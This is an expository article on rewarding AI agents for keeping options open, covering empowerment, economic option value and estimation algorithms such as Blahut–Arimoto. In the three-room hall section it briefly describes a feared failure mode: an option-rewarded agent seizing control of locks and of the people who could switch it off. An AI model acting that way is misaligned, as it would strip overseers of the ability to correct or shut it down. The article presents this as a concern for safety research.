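# Empowerment and option preservation as goals for AI agents

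## What does it mean to reward an agent for its options?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot that acts, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number, and it usually depends on something the agent has brought about, such as a game won or an empty can picked up. A smaller family of objectives pays the agent for what it could still do. Under such an objective a robot that keeps its way back to the corridor open scores better than one that has let the door lock behind it, even if neither has any business in the corridor. An option, in this sense, is a state or goal that the agent could still reach. (Hierarchical reinforcement learning uses the same word for multi-step actions, which are a different thing.)

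Researchers have pursued these objectives for two reasons. Some want an agent that behaves sensibly before anyone has given it a task. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, observe that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and that hardly anyone reaches this preference by working out how life would go with and without one. They suggest that people and animals rely on a general preference for being prepared instead of calculating evolutionary fitness, which no animal could do. Other researchers are concerned with safety, and want an agent that has a task to leave the rest of the world in a usable condition. Attainable utility preservation, the main proposal in Turner's thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals other than its own.

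Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that researchers often have agents maximise it, but that a designer worried about side effects might have an agent minimise it, since an agent with little influence can do little damage.

### The Markov decision process

Nearly all of this work uses the Markov decision process, a model of an agent acting over time. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates it with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's state is its battery charge, high or low. Its actions are searching for cans, waiting for someone to bring one and, when the battery is low, going home to recharge. The transition probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For example, a search that starts with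 a high battery may leave it high or low. The reward is 1 for each can, and −3 if the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything about the past that affects them. Anyone modeling an agent's options must therefore put details such as whether a door is locked into the state, because otherwise the model cannot represent the door locking.

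A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. To compare policies one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards, and the usual choice is the discounted return:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks each reward according to how long the agent must wait for it. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step later counts for nine tenths as much, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another interpretation, in which the agent has a $1-\gamma$ chance on every step, here one in ten, of entering a dead state where it never receives a reward again. Later rewards then count for less because the agent may not survive to collect them.

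The value function is the return that an agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy from there on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma\, v_\pi(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\,]$$

The second form, the Bellman equation, splits the value of a state into the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the can-collecting robot collects an average of 2 cans when it searches and 1 when it waits, a search on a high battery has an even chance of running it low, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the robot searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low, the high-battery state has a value of about 13.8 and the low-battery state about 12.4. Recharging earns no reward, so all of the 12.4 comes from the later searches that a full battery makes possible.

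So an ordinary reward maximiser already takes its options into account, even without being rewarded for having them. Rewarding it for them directly is also easy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* proposes, as the "reward hypothesis", that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal, and the formalism places few restrictions on what that signal can depend on. The transition probabilities determine which states an agent can still reach from $s$, so a designer can count those states and use the count as the reward.

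### Mutual information

Counting reachable states is a good way to measure an agent's options when each action has only one possible result, but it is misleading when chance affects the outcome. An agent in a storm at sea might end up in any of a hundred places, with no control over which.

Mutual information separates control from luck. It builds on entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, which for a variable $X$ is

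$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

and comes out in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The mutual information between an agent's action $A$ and the state $S'$ that follows is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

$$I(A; S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A)$$

Here $H(S' \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose somebody sets a lamp's switch up or down equally often. If the lamp always follows the switch, its state has 1 bit of entropy, and knowing the switch position removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp flickers on and off regardless of the switch, knowing the position doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and the mutual information is 0. If the lamp follows the switch three times in four and otherwise does the opposite,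 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits, about four fifths less than when the lamp always follows the switch.

When an agent earns mutual information as reward, a large first term favours varied futures and a small second term favours actions with predictable outcomes, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Neither variety nor predictability is enough alone. The flickering lamp varies, but the agent cannot control it, and a lamp wired permanently on is predictable but gives the agent nothing to control.

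The mutual information between actions and outcomes depends on how the agent behaves as well as on the world. Someone who always leaves a working switch up transmits 0 bits through it, because nothing varies. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the maximum over all ways of choosing actions. Mutual information is also symmetric, $I(A;S') = I(S';A)$, so it doesn't show whether the action caused the outcome. If a person reads the forecast before picking up an umbrella, the mutual information between umbrella and rain is high, even though the person controls only the umbrella. Salge and colleagues therefore compute empowerment from what happens when the action is set from outside, rather than from observed habits.

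### Terminal, auxiliary and derived

Options can enter an agent's decisions in three ways, and much of the disagreement about them comes from sliding between the three.

An agent may have its options as a terminal goal, which means it values them for their own sake. Its reward then measures only its options. This is attractive because the agent doesn't need a task, but it also gives the agent no reason to finish one. Salge and colleagues say that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a goal that somebody else wants it to reach if the goal state offers little empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* observes that the agent may instead settle in a small area from which it can switch between many states.

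More often designers use options as an auxiliary reward, a term added to the reward for the task:

$$R(s,a) = R_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \beta\, B(s)$$

where $B(s)$ measures the options open in state $s$ and $\beta$ sets how much they count. A penalty for losing options has the same role with a different sign. In *Empowerment-driven Exploration using Mutual Information Estimation* (2018), for instance, the agent trains on the sum of an empowerment reward and whatever reward the environment supplies, which is zero most of the time. The empowerment term is there to get the agent moving while the task gives it nothing to learn from. A safety designer would want the term for another purpose, to deter irreversible damage, and may get more than that. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, expect that maximising empowerment would indeed discourage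 irreversible side effects, but would also encourage interference, in which an agent acts to stop changes it did not cause.

In the derived role, the reward function has no term for options. Options, like the robot's full battery, matter because of what the agent may later do with them, and the value function includes that worth. Economists usually think of open options this way. They use "quasi-option value" for the extra worth of keeping a choice open when information will arrive before one has to make it. Derived value disappears when its source does, so the charged battery is worth nothing to the robot once the office throws out its last can.

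In the auxiliary role, the agent in effect has two terminal goals, the task and its options, with $\beta$ setting their relative weight. The designer may add $B(s)$ only because they believe that an agent with open options will do its task better or more safely, but the reward doesn't encode that reason. The agent receives one number per step and maximises the total, so a unit of reward from $\beta B(s)$ is worth exactly as much to it as a unit from the task, even when the options serve no purpose.

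The can-collecting robot shows how this goes wrong. Suppose its designer, tired of rescuing it, adds a bonus of 2 for every step it begins with a high battery. The designer cares about charge only because charged robots collect cans. With the bonus, the old policy of searching and recharging is worth about 27.6 from a high battery, while waiting there forever earns 3 a step and is worth 30. The best policy is now to keep waiting, and over the long run the robot collects a quarter fewer cans than before. Any bonus above about 1.2 has the same effect. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* likewise warns that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may find ways to take them but lose the game.

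This is a special case of the gap between an agent's reward and its designer's goals. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the designer's job as defining rewards whose maximisation achieves the designer's goals. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models the usual outcome, in which the agent optimises a proxy $\hat r$ for the designer's true preferences $r^*$. An option bonus widens the gap whenever having more options does not serve the designer's purposes.

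One kind of added reward is an exception to the argument. If the bonus on each step is $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, for some bounded function $\Phi$ of the state, the discounted bonuses over any infinite sequence of states add up to $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which no action can change. Such a bonus can speed up learning but doesn't change which policy is best, so it doesn't help a designer who wants the finished agent to keep options open that it would otherwise close.

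Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an agent may gather power as a means to later reward or out of an intrinsic drive for control. These motives can be hard to tell apart from outside. They imagine a choice between a region with many possible actions and a region with few, where both give the same short-term reward, and suggest that a pure reward maximiser might be indifferent while an empowerment-seeker would prefer the region with more actions. But a reward maximiser with $\gamma$ near 1 also prefers that region if it expects better rewards there later, so the two agents differ only where the extra actions lead to nothing that the task rewards.

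Derived value has its own limits as a guide to behaviour. Options and power help with many goals, but *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that showing that something would advance a goal is easier than showing that an agent will pursue it, since agents have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one. Different goals can also favour different choices, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that no notion of power useful across goals in this way can rank every choice an agent might face.

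### A hall with three rooms

We can compare these ideas with a small example. An agent stands in a hall with three doors, to rooms A, B and C. On each step it can wait in the hall or enter one of the rooms. Each door locks permanently behind the agent, so an agent that enters A can no longer reach B, C or the hall. One room holds a prize that gives a reward of 1 on entry. All other rewards are 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

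If the agent knows that the prize is in A and is rewarded only for getting it, entering A now is worth 1, and waiting one step first is worth $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. The agent should therefore enter immediately. Losing B and C doesn't reduce its reward, because the prize is in neither.

If the agent is rewarded for keeping doors open, whether or not it uses them, researchers worry about three outcomes. The agent may hoard options, staying in the hall to keep all three doors open and never collecting the prize it was built to collect. It may become inactive, refusing even useful steps because nearly everything worth doing closes some door. Or it may seek power, taking control of the locks and of the people who could shut it in or switch it off, because both can take away its options.

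## When does economics say that open options are worth paying for?

In the hall with three rooms, the agent could let B and C lock without losing anything because it knew the prize was in A. If A had only been its best guess, keeping those two doors open might have been quite valuable. Economists have studied this sort of choice since the 1970s, first for roads and other development that would destroy wild land, and later for factories. In their models, an open option is worth paying for when the agent doesn't know which choice is best, can't undo the choice, and will learn something useful if it waits.

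### Irreversible development

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. A planner doing an ordinary cost–benefit analysis would estimate the average future value of the road and of the forests, and build if the road was worth more. Henry proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner doesn't dislike risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made much the same argument for leaving a natural area undeveloped for the time being.

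The economist Michael Hanemann later recast the argument in a simpler form, which Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out. A planner has a tract of wild land and two periods in which to decide its use. The planner can leave it wild at first ($d = 0$) or develop it ($d = 1$), and development is permanent. The first period's benefits, $B_1$, are known. The second period's benefits, $B_2$, depend on something the planner doesn't yet know, $\theta$, such as whether a plant growing there has medical uses. If the planner leaves the land wild and learns $\theta$ before the second period, they can pick the better use each time:

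$$V_{\text{learn}}(0) = B_1(0) + \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\, B_2(1,\theta)\}\big]$$

If no news will come, the planner has to pick whichever use is better on average:

$$V_{\text{blind}}(0) = B_1(0) + \max\{\mathbb{E}[B_2(0,\theta)],\, \mathbb{E}[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$$

Developing at once is worth $B_1(1) + \mathbb{E}[B_2(1,\theta)]$ in either case, since by the time any news arrives there is nothing left to decide.

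The two formulas differ only in the order of averaging and choosing, and choosing after the news can't be worse on average. Suppose the forest will turn out to be worth 10 or 0, with even chances, and the road 6 for certain. A planner without news compares 5 with 6 and builds, for a value of 6. A planner who will know the forest's worth keeps it when it is worth 10 and builds when it is worth 0, which averages 8. Quasi-option value is this difference, here 2:

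$$\text{QOV} = V_{\text{learn}}(0) - V_{\text{blind}}(0) \ge 0$$

Both terms assume that the planner has left the land wild. Quasi-option value is therefore the value of information conditional on having kept the choice open. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, distinguished it from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The distinction matters when the planner ought to develop immediately. Information is then worth nothing, because the planner can't use it after developing, but quasi-option value can still be positive.

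The economist Myrick Freeman argued that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. They also pointed out that Arrow and Fisher never treated irreversibility as enough to rule out development. It reduces the benefit of developing, and the planner still has to weigh the remaining benefit against the costs.

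To show how large the effect might be, Fisher and Hanemann used a wild perennial relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders might one day develop a perennial crop from it, but only if its habitat survives. Using partly invented figures, they put the expected future benefit of preserving the habitat at $0.763 billion and of developing it at $3.111 billion. Preserving the habitat also lets a planner develop it later, after finding out what the plant is good for. This option is worth $0.328 billion, so developing now is right only if the present gain is larger than that. A planner who looked only at the expected benefits would develop now for any present gain.

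### A factory that can wait

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied similar reasoning to firms. Their real options approach treats an investment opportunity like a financial call option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a set price. *TIØ 1* (Siddiqui, 2011), a set of lectures on the book, uses the example of a factory that costs 1,600 and produces one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will change to either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there forever. The interest rate is 10%.

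The expected price next year is still 200, and 200 a year forever, starting next year, is worth $200/0.1 = 2{,}000$ today. The net present value of building now, which is everything the factory will earn minus what it costs, is

$$-1{,}600 + 200 + 2{,}000 = 600$$

The rule usually taught in business schools is to invest whenever this number is positive. But the firm could also wait a year and build only if the price rises. It would then pay the 1,600 a year later, which is equivalent to 1,455 today, for earnings worth $300/0.1 = 3{,}000$. It would do so half the time:

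$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-1{,}455 + 3{,}000) \approx 773$$

Waiting is worth 173 more than building now. If the price falls, a firm that has already built has spent 1,600 to receive 200 this year and later earnings worth 1,000, so it loses 400. A firm that waited avoids that loss. If the price rises, the firm that waited has missed 200 of revenue but saved 145 by paying later, so it is 55 worse off. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average gain from waiting is half of 400 minus half of 55, or about 173.

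*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes the same result as a hidden cost of building. A firm that builds today spends 1,600 and gives up an opportunity worth 773 to get a factory worth 2,200. Some evidence suggests that real firms take this cost into account. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with the capacity decisions of Canadian copper mines and found that it explained both the size and the timing of their investments, while the data rejected the net present value rule.

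### Three rooms and a hidden prize

Now suppose the agent in the hall knows only that the prize is equally likely to be in A, B or C. Each door still locks behind the agent, the prize is still worth 1, and the discount factor is still 0.9. Entering a room immediately has an expected value of $1/3$, or about 0.33.

If a light will come on over the right door after one step, the agent can wait and then collect the prize for certain, so waiting is worth $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. If no light will ever come on, waiting only delays the guess and is worth $0.9 \times 1/3 = 0.3$.

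The quasi-option value is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$, which is what the light is worth to an agent that waits. The agent's total gain from waiting is slightly smaller, $0.9 - 0.33 = 0.57$, because postponing a guess lowers its value by $0.33 - 0.3 = 0.03$. Waiting can be the better choice even if the light is unreliable. If the light picks the right door with probability $p$, waiting is worth $0.9p$, which exceeds $1/3$ when $p$ is above 0.37, slightly more than the 0.33 probability of picking the right door by chance.

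Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the 0.57. They compare the best that a decision maker can do when waiting is allowed with the best they can do when they must act now or never. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that this was equivalent to the environmental economists' measure, since postponing is valuable only if one learns something by it. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent*, showed that the two can differ, and split the Dixit–Pindyck value into two parts:

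$$\text{DPOV} = \text{QOV} + \text{PPV}$$

The pure postponement value (PPV) is what the decision maker gains or loses by waiting when no news will come. It is −0.03 for the agent in the hall. For the factory it is −55, because building a year later without news is worth $600/1.1 = 545$ instead of 600. The factory's quasi-option value is then $773 - 545 \approx 227$, and adding the PPV of −55 gives the earlier figure of 173.

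The postponement part can also be positive, even without uncertainty. If the agent knows that the prize is in A and will grow to 1.2 by the next step, waiting is worth $0.9 \times 1.2 = 1.08$, compared with 1 for entering now. Mensink and Requate therefore treat this part as a matter of timing, separate from information.

Fisher's equivalence does hold in some cases. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, trace the difference between the two values to what an uninformed decision maker would do. If there were no light to wait for, the agent in the hall would guess at once, so it loses something by waiting and the two values differ. If entering any room cost exactly $1/3$, a blind guess would be worth nothing now or later, so the agent would lose nothing by waiting and both values would be 0.6.

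A positive Dixit–Pindyck value always means that one should wait, but a positive quasi-option value justifies waiting only if it outweighs the cost of delay. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, considers a project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or 0 with even chances, so acting now is worth 1 on average. If the decision maker can learn the return by waiting one period, waiting is worth $1.5\beta$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor, and $0.5\beta$ of that is quasi-option value. Below $\beta = 2/3$, it is better to act immediately, although the quasi-option value is still positive.

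### Removing one condition at a time

According to the OECD's guidance on cost–benefit analysis, uncertainty and irreversibility change the decision rule only when there is also a chance to learn.

| | Enter a room now | Wait one step | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 0.33 | 0.90 | 600 | 773 |
| No uncertainty | 1.00 | 0.90 | 600 | 545 |
| No irreversibility | 0.93 | 0.90 | 827 | 773 |
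| No learning | 0.33 | 0.30 | 600 | 545 |

Waiting is the better choice only in the top row. Without uncertainty, the agent already knows that the prize is in A and the firm already knows that the price will stay at 200, so waiting only causes delay. Without learning, waiting gives them no new information to use in their decision.

The agent and the firm lose nothing by moving early if they can reverse their choices. Suppose the doors don't lock and the rooms open directly into one another. The agent may as well try a room at once. It finds the prize one time in three, and otherwise walks to the right room when the light comes on, for an expected total of $1/3 + 2/3 \times 0.9 = 0.93$. Similarly, if the firm can sell its factory next year for the full 1,600, it can invest now, collect its first 200, and sell if the price falls.

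Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. If the agent has to go back through the hall to change rooms, correcting a mistake takes an extra step. Entering now is then worth only $1/3 + 2/3 \times 0.81 = 0.87$, so waiting is slightly better again. Whether the agent should wait depends on how much it would lose by undoing the choice compared with delaying it.

For an open option to be worth paying for, the decision maker must also be able to wait. As Pindyck observes, a firm that must invest now or never has no option to lose, so the ordinary net present value rule is correct for it.

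### When uncertainty or learning doesn't favour waiting

Greater uncertainty about the future is often a reason for an agent to keep more options open, but there are important exceptions.

News has value only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose next year's widget price will be 250 or 150, instead of 300 or 100. Even at 150, a factory built next year is worth 1,650, which is more than it costs, so the firm will build at either price. Waiting therefore has no quasi-option value, and building now is worth 600, compared with 545 for waiting.

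The direction of the uncertainty matters too. Suppose the higher price becomes 500 instead of 300 while the lower one stays at 100. Building now is then worth 1,600 and waiting 1,773, and the difference is 173 as before. The future price is much more uncertain, but the advantage of waiting hasn't grown, because it comes from being able to avoid building when the price is low. A firm that waits still builds when the price is high. Siddiqui calls this the bad news principle and credits it to Ben Bernanke. If both prices move further from an unchanged average, the bad outcome becomes worse and the case for waiting becomes stronger. When next year's price will be 50% above or below today's, the firm should build at once if today's price is over 249, and that threshold rises to 388 when the change is 75% either way.

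A more serious exception arises when only development can reveal what development is worth. Arrow and Fisher assumed that this information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Freeman considered the case where it would not, and Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the argument for some development. In their example of oil off the coast of California, nobody can tell whether a rock formation holds enough oil to sell until somebody drills, so a company can't find out by delaying its exploratory wells.

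How far this weakens the original argument depends on the kind of uncertainty. Fisher and Hanemann think that the main unknowns in most environmental decisions are the damage development will do and the value of what it would destroy, and that research can settle these without development. A biologist can study a plant's medical properties while the land stays wild. Even where development is the only way to learn, a little may be enough, since drilling a few test wells doesn't commit anyone to developing a whole oil field. Hanemann found that some standard conclusions need modifying when a planner can develop part of an area instead of all or none of it.

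Uncertainty about costs can favor either waiting or starting, depending on how the firm can learn the true cost. If next year's construction cost will be either 2,400 or 800, while the widget price stays at 200, waiting is worth 636 and building now is worth 600, so the firm should wait. Siddiqui notes that a firm that can learn the true cost only by starting construction may do better to begin the first phase.

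Whether the agent in the hall should wait depends on where its information will come from. If a light is coming that will show what is in the rooms, it should wait. If it can find out what is in a room only by going in, it learns nothing by waiting, and each step in the hall reduces the value of its eventual guess by a tenth. An agent built to keep its options open would wait in both cases, which is right only if the light is coming.

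### The cost of waiting too long

An option that is worth keeping open today may not be tomorrow. According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), an investor should stop waiting and invest once deferring the project costs more than the expected value of the information that waiting would bring.

The factory shows where the line falls. Write $I$ for its cost. A firm that waits avoids a loss of $I - 1{,}200$ if the price falls, and gives up $200 - I/11$ if it rises, where $I/11$ is what it saves by paying a year later. The two outcomes are equally likely, so waiting and building are equally good when

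$$I - 1{,}200 = 200 - \frac{I}{11}$$

which gives $I \approx 1{,}283$. A firm that can build for less should do so at once, even though the price may fall and it can never get its money back. At the other extreme, if the factory costs more than 3,300, it isn't worth building even at the higher price, and the opportunity is worth nothing.

In the hall, waiting is worthwhile only if the light comes on soon enough. If it comes on after $n$ steps, waiting for it is worth $0.9^n$, which is about 0.35 for ten steps and 0.31 for eleven. A guess now is worth 0.33, so the agent should wait at most ten steps for certain knowledge. An agent that sees the light after one step but hesitates, entering the right room only at the eleventh step, also does worse than an agent that picks a door at random at the start does on average.

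Options can also disappear while their holder waits. Pindyck mentions a rival entering a market with room for only one firm, and a patent or mineral lease that is about to run out. Suppose that somebody else takes the prize during the agent's one-step wait with probability $r$. Waiting is then worth $0.9(1-r)$, and the agent should guess now if $r$ is above about 0.63. After the wait, the doors to B and C would still be open, but the prize would probably be gone.

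### Why the reward needs no term for options

Like the can-collecting robot with its full battery, the agent in the hall needs no bonus for keeping its options open. It will wait for the light because waiting maximizes its discounted reward, provided its state includes what it knows about the prize as well as its position.

Quasi-option value is still useful to a planner who ignores what they may learn later and replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages. Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a shadow tax on development that corrects this planner's decision. They add that it isn't a separate benefit in an analysis that already accounts for later learning. If an agent already plans for what it may learn, a designer who also gives it a bonus for keeping options open counts the value of those options twice.

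Chávez and Shachter (2013), in *Decision Flexibility*, prove a related result for decisions under uncertainty in general. They define the "brittleness" of an action as the amount by which it is expected to fall short of the best action for whatever situation turns up:

$$\text{brittleness}(d_i) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\max_d v(d, X) - v(d_i, X)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the unknown situation and $v(d,X)$ the value of taking action $d$ in it. The average of the maximum is the same whichever action one takes, so making brittleness as small as possible is the same as making the expected value of $v(d_i, X)$ as large as possible. Somebody who maximises expected value therefore gets this kind of flexibility for free. (The economist David Kreps proved a theorem about people who are unsure of their own future tastes, which treats a preference for larger menus in a similar way.)

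The result covers only the possibilities that the decision maker has included in the model, so an agent that is wrongly certain the prize is in A will discover its mistake only after the door has locked behind it. Chávez and Shachter call the included possibilities "Small World" uncertainties and those nobody thought of "Large World" uncertainties. In their example, a planner ferrying missionaries across a river past hostile cannibals has prepared for a broken oar and a thunderstorm, but the boat springs a leak. They doubt that anyone could plan for every such surprise. They suggest testing how well a decision holds up when the known uncertainties change, as a clue to how it would hold up against unknown ones.

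## How does empowerment measure control over the future?

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It measures how much an agent's choice of actions can affect what the agent will later sense, whether or not any of it is worth having. An economist valuing an open option, by contrast, needs at least a rough idea of what the option might turn out to be worth.

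Klyubin and his coauthors were motivated by the evolutionary argument behind the corkscrew example. Natural selection gives organisms too little direct feedback to prepare them for every situation separately, so a general preference for being prepared would serve them well if it kept working when their bodies changed. They wanted a measure that would apply in the same way to sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social status and money in a bank account. Salge and colleagues reviewed the field in 2013 and considered the evidence that real organisms behave like this inconclusive.

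### The capacity of a channel

In information theory, a channel is anything that turns an input into an output with certain probabilities, such as a noisy telephone line. Its capacity is the largest amount of information that it can carry. For empowerment, the input is a sequence of $n$ actions and the output is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. The $n$-step empowerment of a state $s$ is the capacity of this channel:

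$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

The maximum is over all ways of picking action sequences at random. The agent doesn't carry out these sequences, which are used only to measure what it could do. To choose an action, it usually compares the states it could move to next and moves to the one with the highest empowerment.

In a deterministic world, knowing the actions removes all uncertainty about the outcome. The mutual information is then the entropy of the outcome, which is largest when every reachable outcome is equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can reach. In the hall with three rooms, the agent can wait or enter A, B or C, so its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Once a door has locked behind it, every action leaves it where it is, and its empowerment is $\log_2 1 =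 0$ bits. An agent that maximises only empowerment will therefore stay in the hall, even if it knows where the prize is.

Having several ways to reach the same outcome doesn't increase empowerment. Over two steps, the agent in the hall has 16 possible sequences. Waiting twice leaves it in the hall, and the other fifteen sequences end in the rooms, five in each. If it picked all 16 equally often, it would rarely end up in the hall, and its actions would convey only 1.82 bits. The maximum is again 2 bits, which it gets by waiting twice a quarter of the time and choosing each of the other fifteen sequences one time in twenty. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that in any deterministic world, the best probability for a sequence is inversely proportional to the number of sequences with the same result.

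### When control is unreliable

Suppose the floor of the hall is slippery. Whichever of the four places the agent aims for, it gets there 70% of the time and ends up in each of the other three 10% of the time. It can still reach all four, so counting outcomes would still give 2 bits. But even when we know what the agent was trying to do, some uncertainty about the result remains:

$$H(S' \mid A) = -0.7\log_2 0.7 - 3 \times 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 1.36$$

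Its empowerment is therefore $2 - 1.36 = 0.64$ bits, less than the 1 bit of somebody with a single working light switch.

### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

On the slippery floor all four actions are equally unreliable, so the best mix for measuring empowerment uses each action equally often. When some actions are more reliable than others, the best mix is harder to find. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972, finds it by repeatedly adjusting the mix. For example, an agent might be able to either stay in the hall or try the door to A, which sticks half the time.

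1. Start with an even mix, so that the agent tries the door half the time. It then ends up in the hall with probability 3/4 and in A with probability 1/4.
2. For each action, calculate how much its results differ from the average results of the mix:

$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{p(s')}$$

   This gives 0.415 bits for staying and 0.208 for trying the door.

3. Multiply the probability of each action by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Staying rises to 0.536 and trying the door falls to 0.464.
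4. Repeat the second and third steps until the average of $d(a)$ stops changing.

The average starts at 0.311 bits, rises to 0.317 after one adjustment, and eventually reaches 0.322, when the agent tries the door 40% of the time. Both actions then have the same $d(a)$, so shifting probability between them can't raise the average further. If the door never stuck, the agent's empowerment would be 1 bit.

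The algorithm has to go through every sequence of actions. An agent with five actions has 3,125 five-step sequences and almost 10 million ten-step ones. The algorithm also requires the transition probabilities and has to go through every state. An agent that sees a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels could see $2^{400}$ different images, a number with 121 digits.

### Guessing the actions from the result

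Mohamed and Rezende avoid this enumeration by working backwards. Because mutual information is symmetric, it also equals the uncertainty about the actions minus the uncertainty that remains for somebody who sees where the agent started and where it ended up. They train a neural network $q$, the decoder, to guess the actions from those two states. Whatever the quality of its guesses,

$$I(A; S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A \mid S', s)\big]$$

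The two sides are equal when the decoder's probabilities are correct. Suppose the agent tries the sticky door 40% of the time. If we find it in the hall, the chance that it tried the door is 1/4. A decoder that has learned this probability gives the exact answer, 0.322 bits. A decoder that guesses 50–50 whenever it finds the agent in the hall gives 0.17 bits. A badly trained decoder therefore makes an agent look less empowered than it is.

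Training alternates between two steps. First, the decoder learns from records of what the agent did and where it ended up. Then the distribution over action sequences shifts towards those that the decoder can identify. Another network learns to estimate the empowerment of a state directly. The agent can learn all of this from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities.

Mohamed and Rezende compared their empowerment estimates with exact values in rooms with at most 400 states. The estimates and exact values had a correlation of 1.00 in a two-room environment, and were highest in the same places, such as the centre of a large room. They had no exact values for larger worlds, so they looked at how agents behaved. An agent in a maze filling with lava built a wall to hold it back, and another learned to escape a predator. Both behaviours are sensible, but an agent could show them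 even if its estimates were quite inaccurate.

### Learning skills

A fixed sequence of actions is a poor way to get anywhere if the world keeps pushing the agent off course. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, replaced sequences with skills. A skill is a policy that chooses each action in response to the current state. (They call skills "options", in the sense used in hierarchical reinforcement learning.)

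The agent picks a skill $\Omega$ at random and follows it to the end, and a network then tries to work out which skill it was. The agent's reward is

$$r = \log_2 q(\Omega \mid s_0, s_f) - \log_2 p(\Omega \mid s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the first state and $s_f$ the last. With 30 equally likely skills, a confident correct guess earns $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits, and a network that can do no better than chance gives a reward of 0. Skills that end in the same place are hard to tell apart and earn less, so training pushes them towards different places. The average reward estimates the agent's empowerment, counting only what it has learned to do. Gregor and colleagues think that this is the right thing to count, because a possibility that an agent can't learn to use is of no use to it.

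The method explores poorly. When the agent first reaches a new state, the network hasn't yet learned which skill leads there, so it predicts the wrong one and the agent gets a low reward for finding something new. The reward also changes as the network learns, and *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) attributes unstable training to this noisy signal. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) points out that fixing the number of skills in advance also caps the empowerment that the agent can discover. With 30 skills, the cap is 4.9 bits.

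A second algorithm by Gregor and colleagues has no fixed list of skills. In a 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms, it found about 403 distinguishable destinations within 25 steps. In another test, the agent could change which two digits appeared in an image, but the handwriting varied at random. It learned to control 99.5 of the 100 possible pairs and didn't count the handwriting as under its control.

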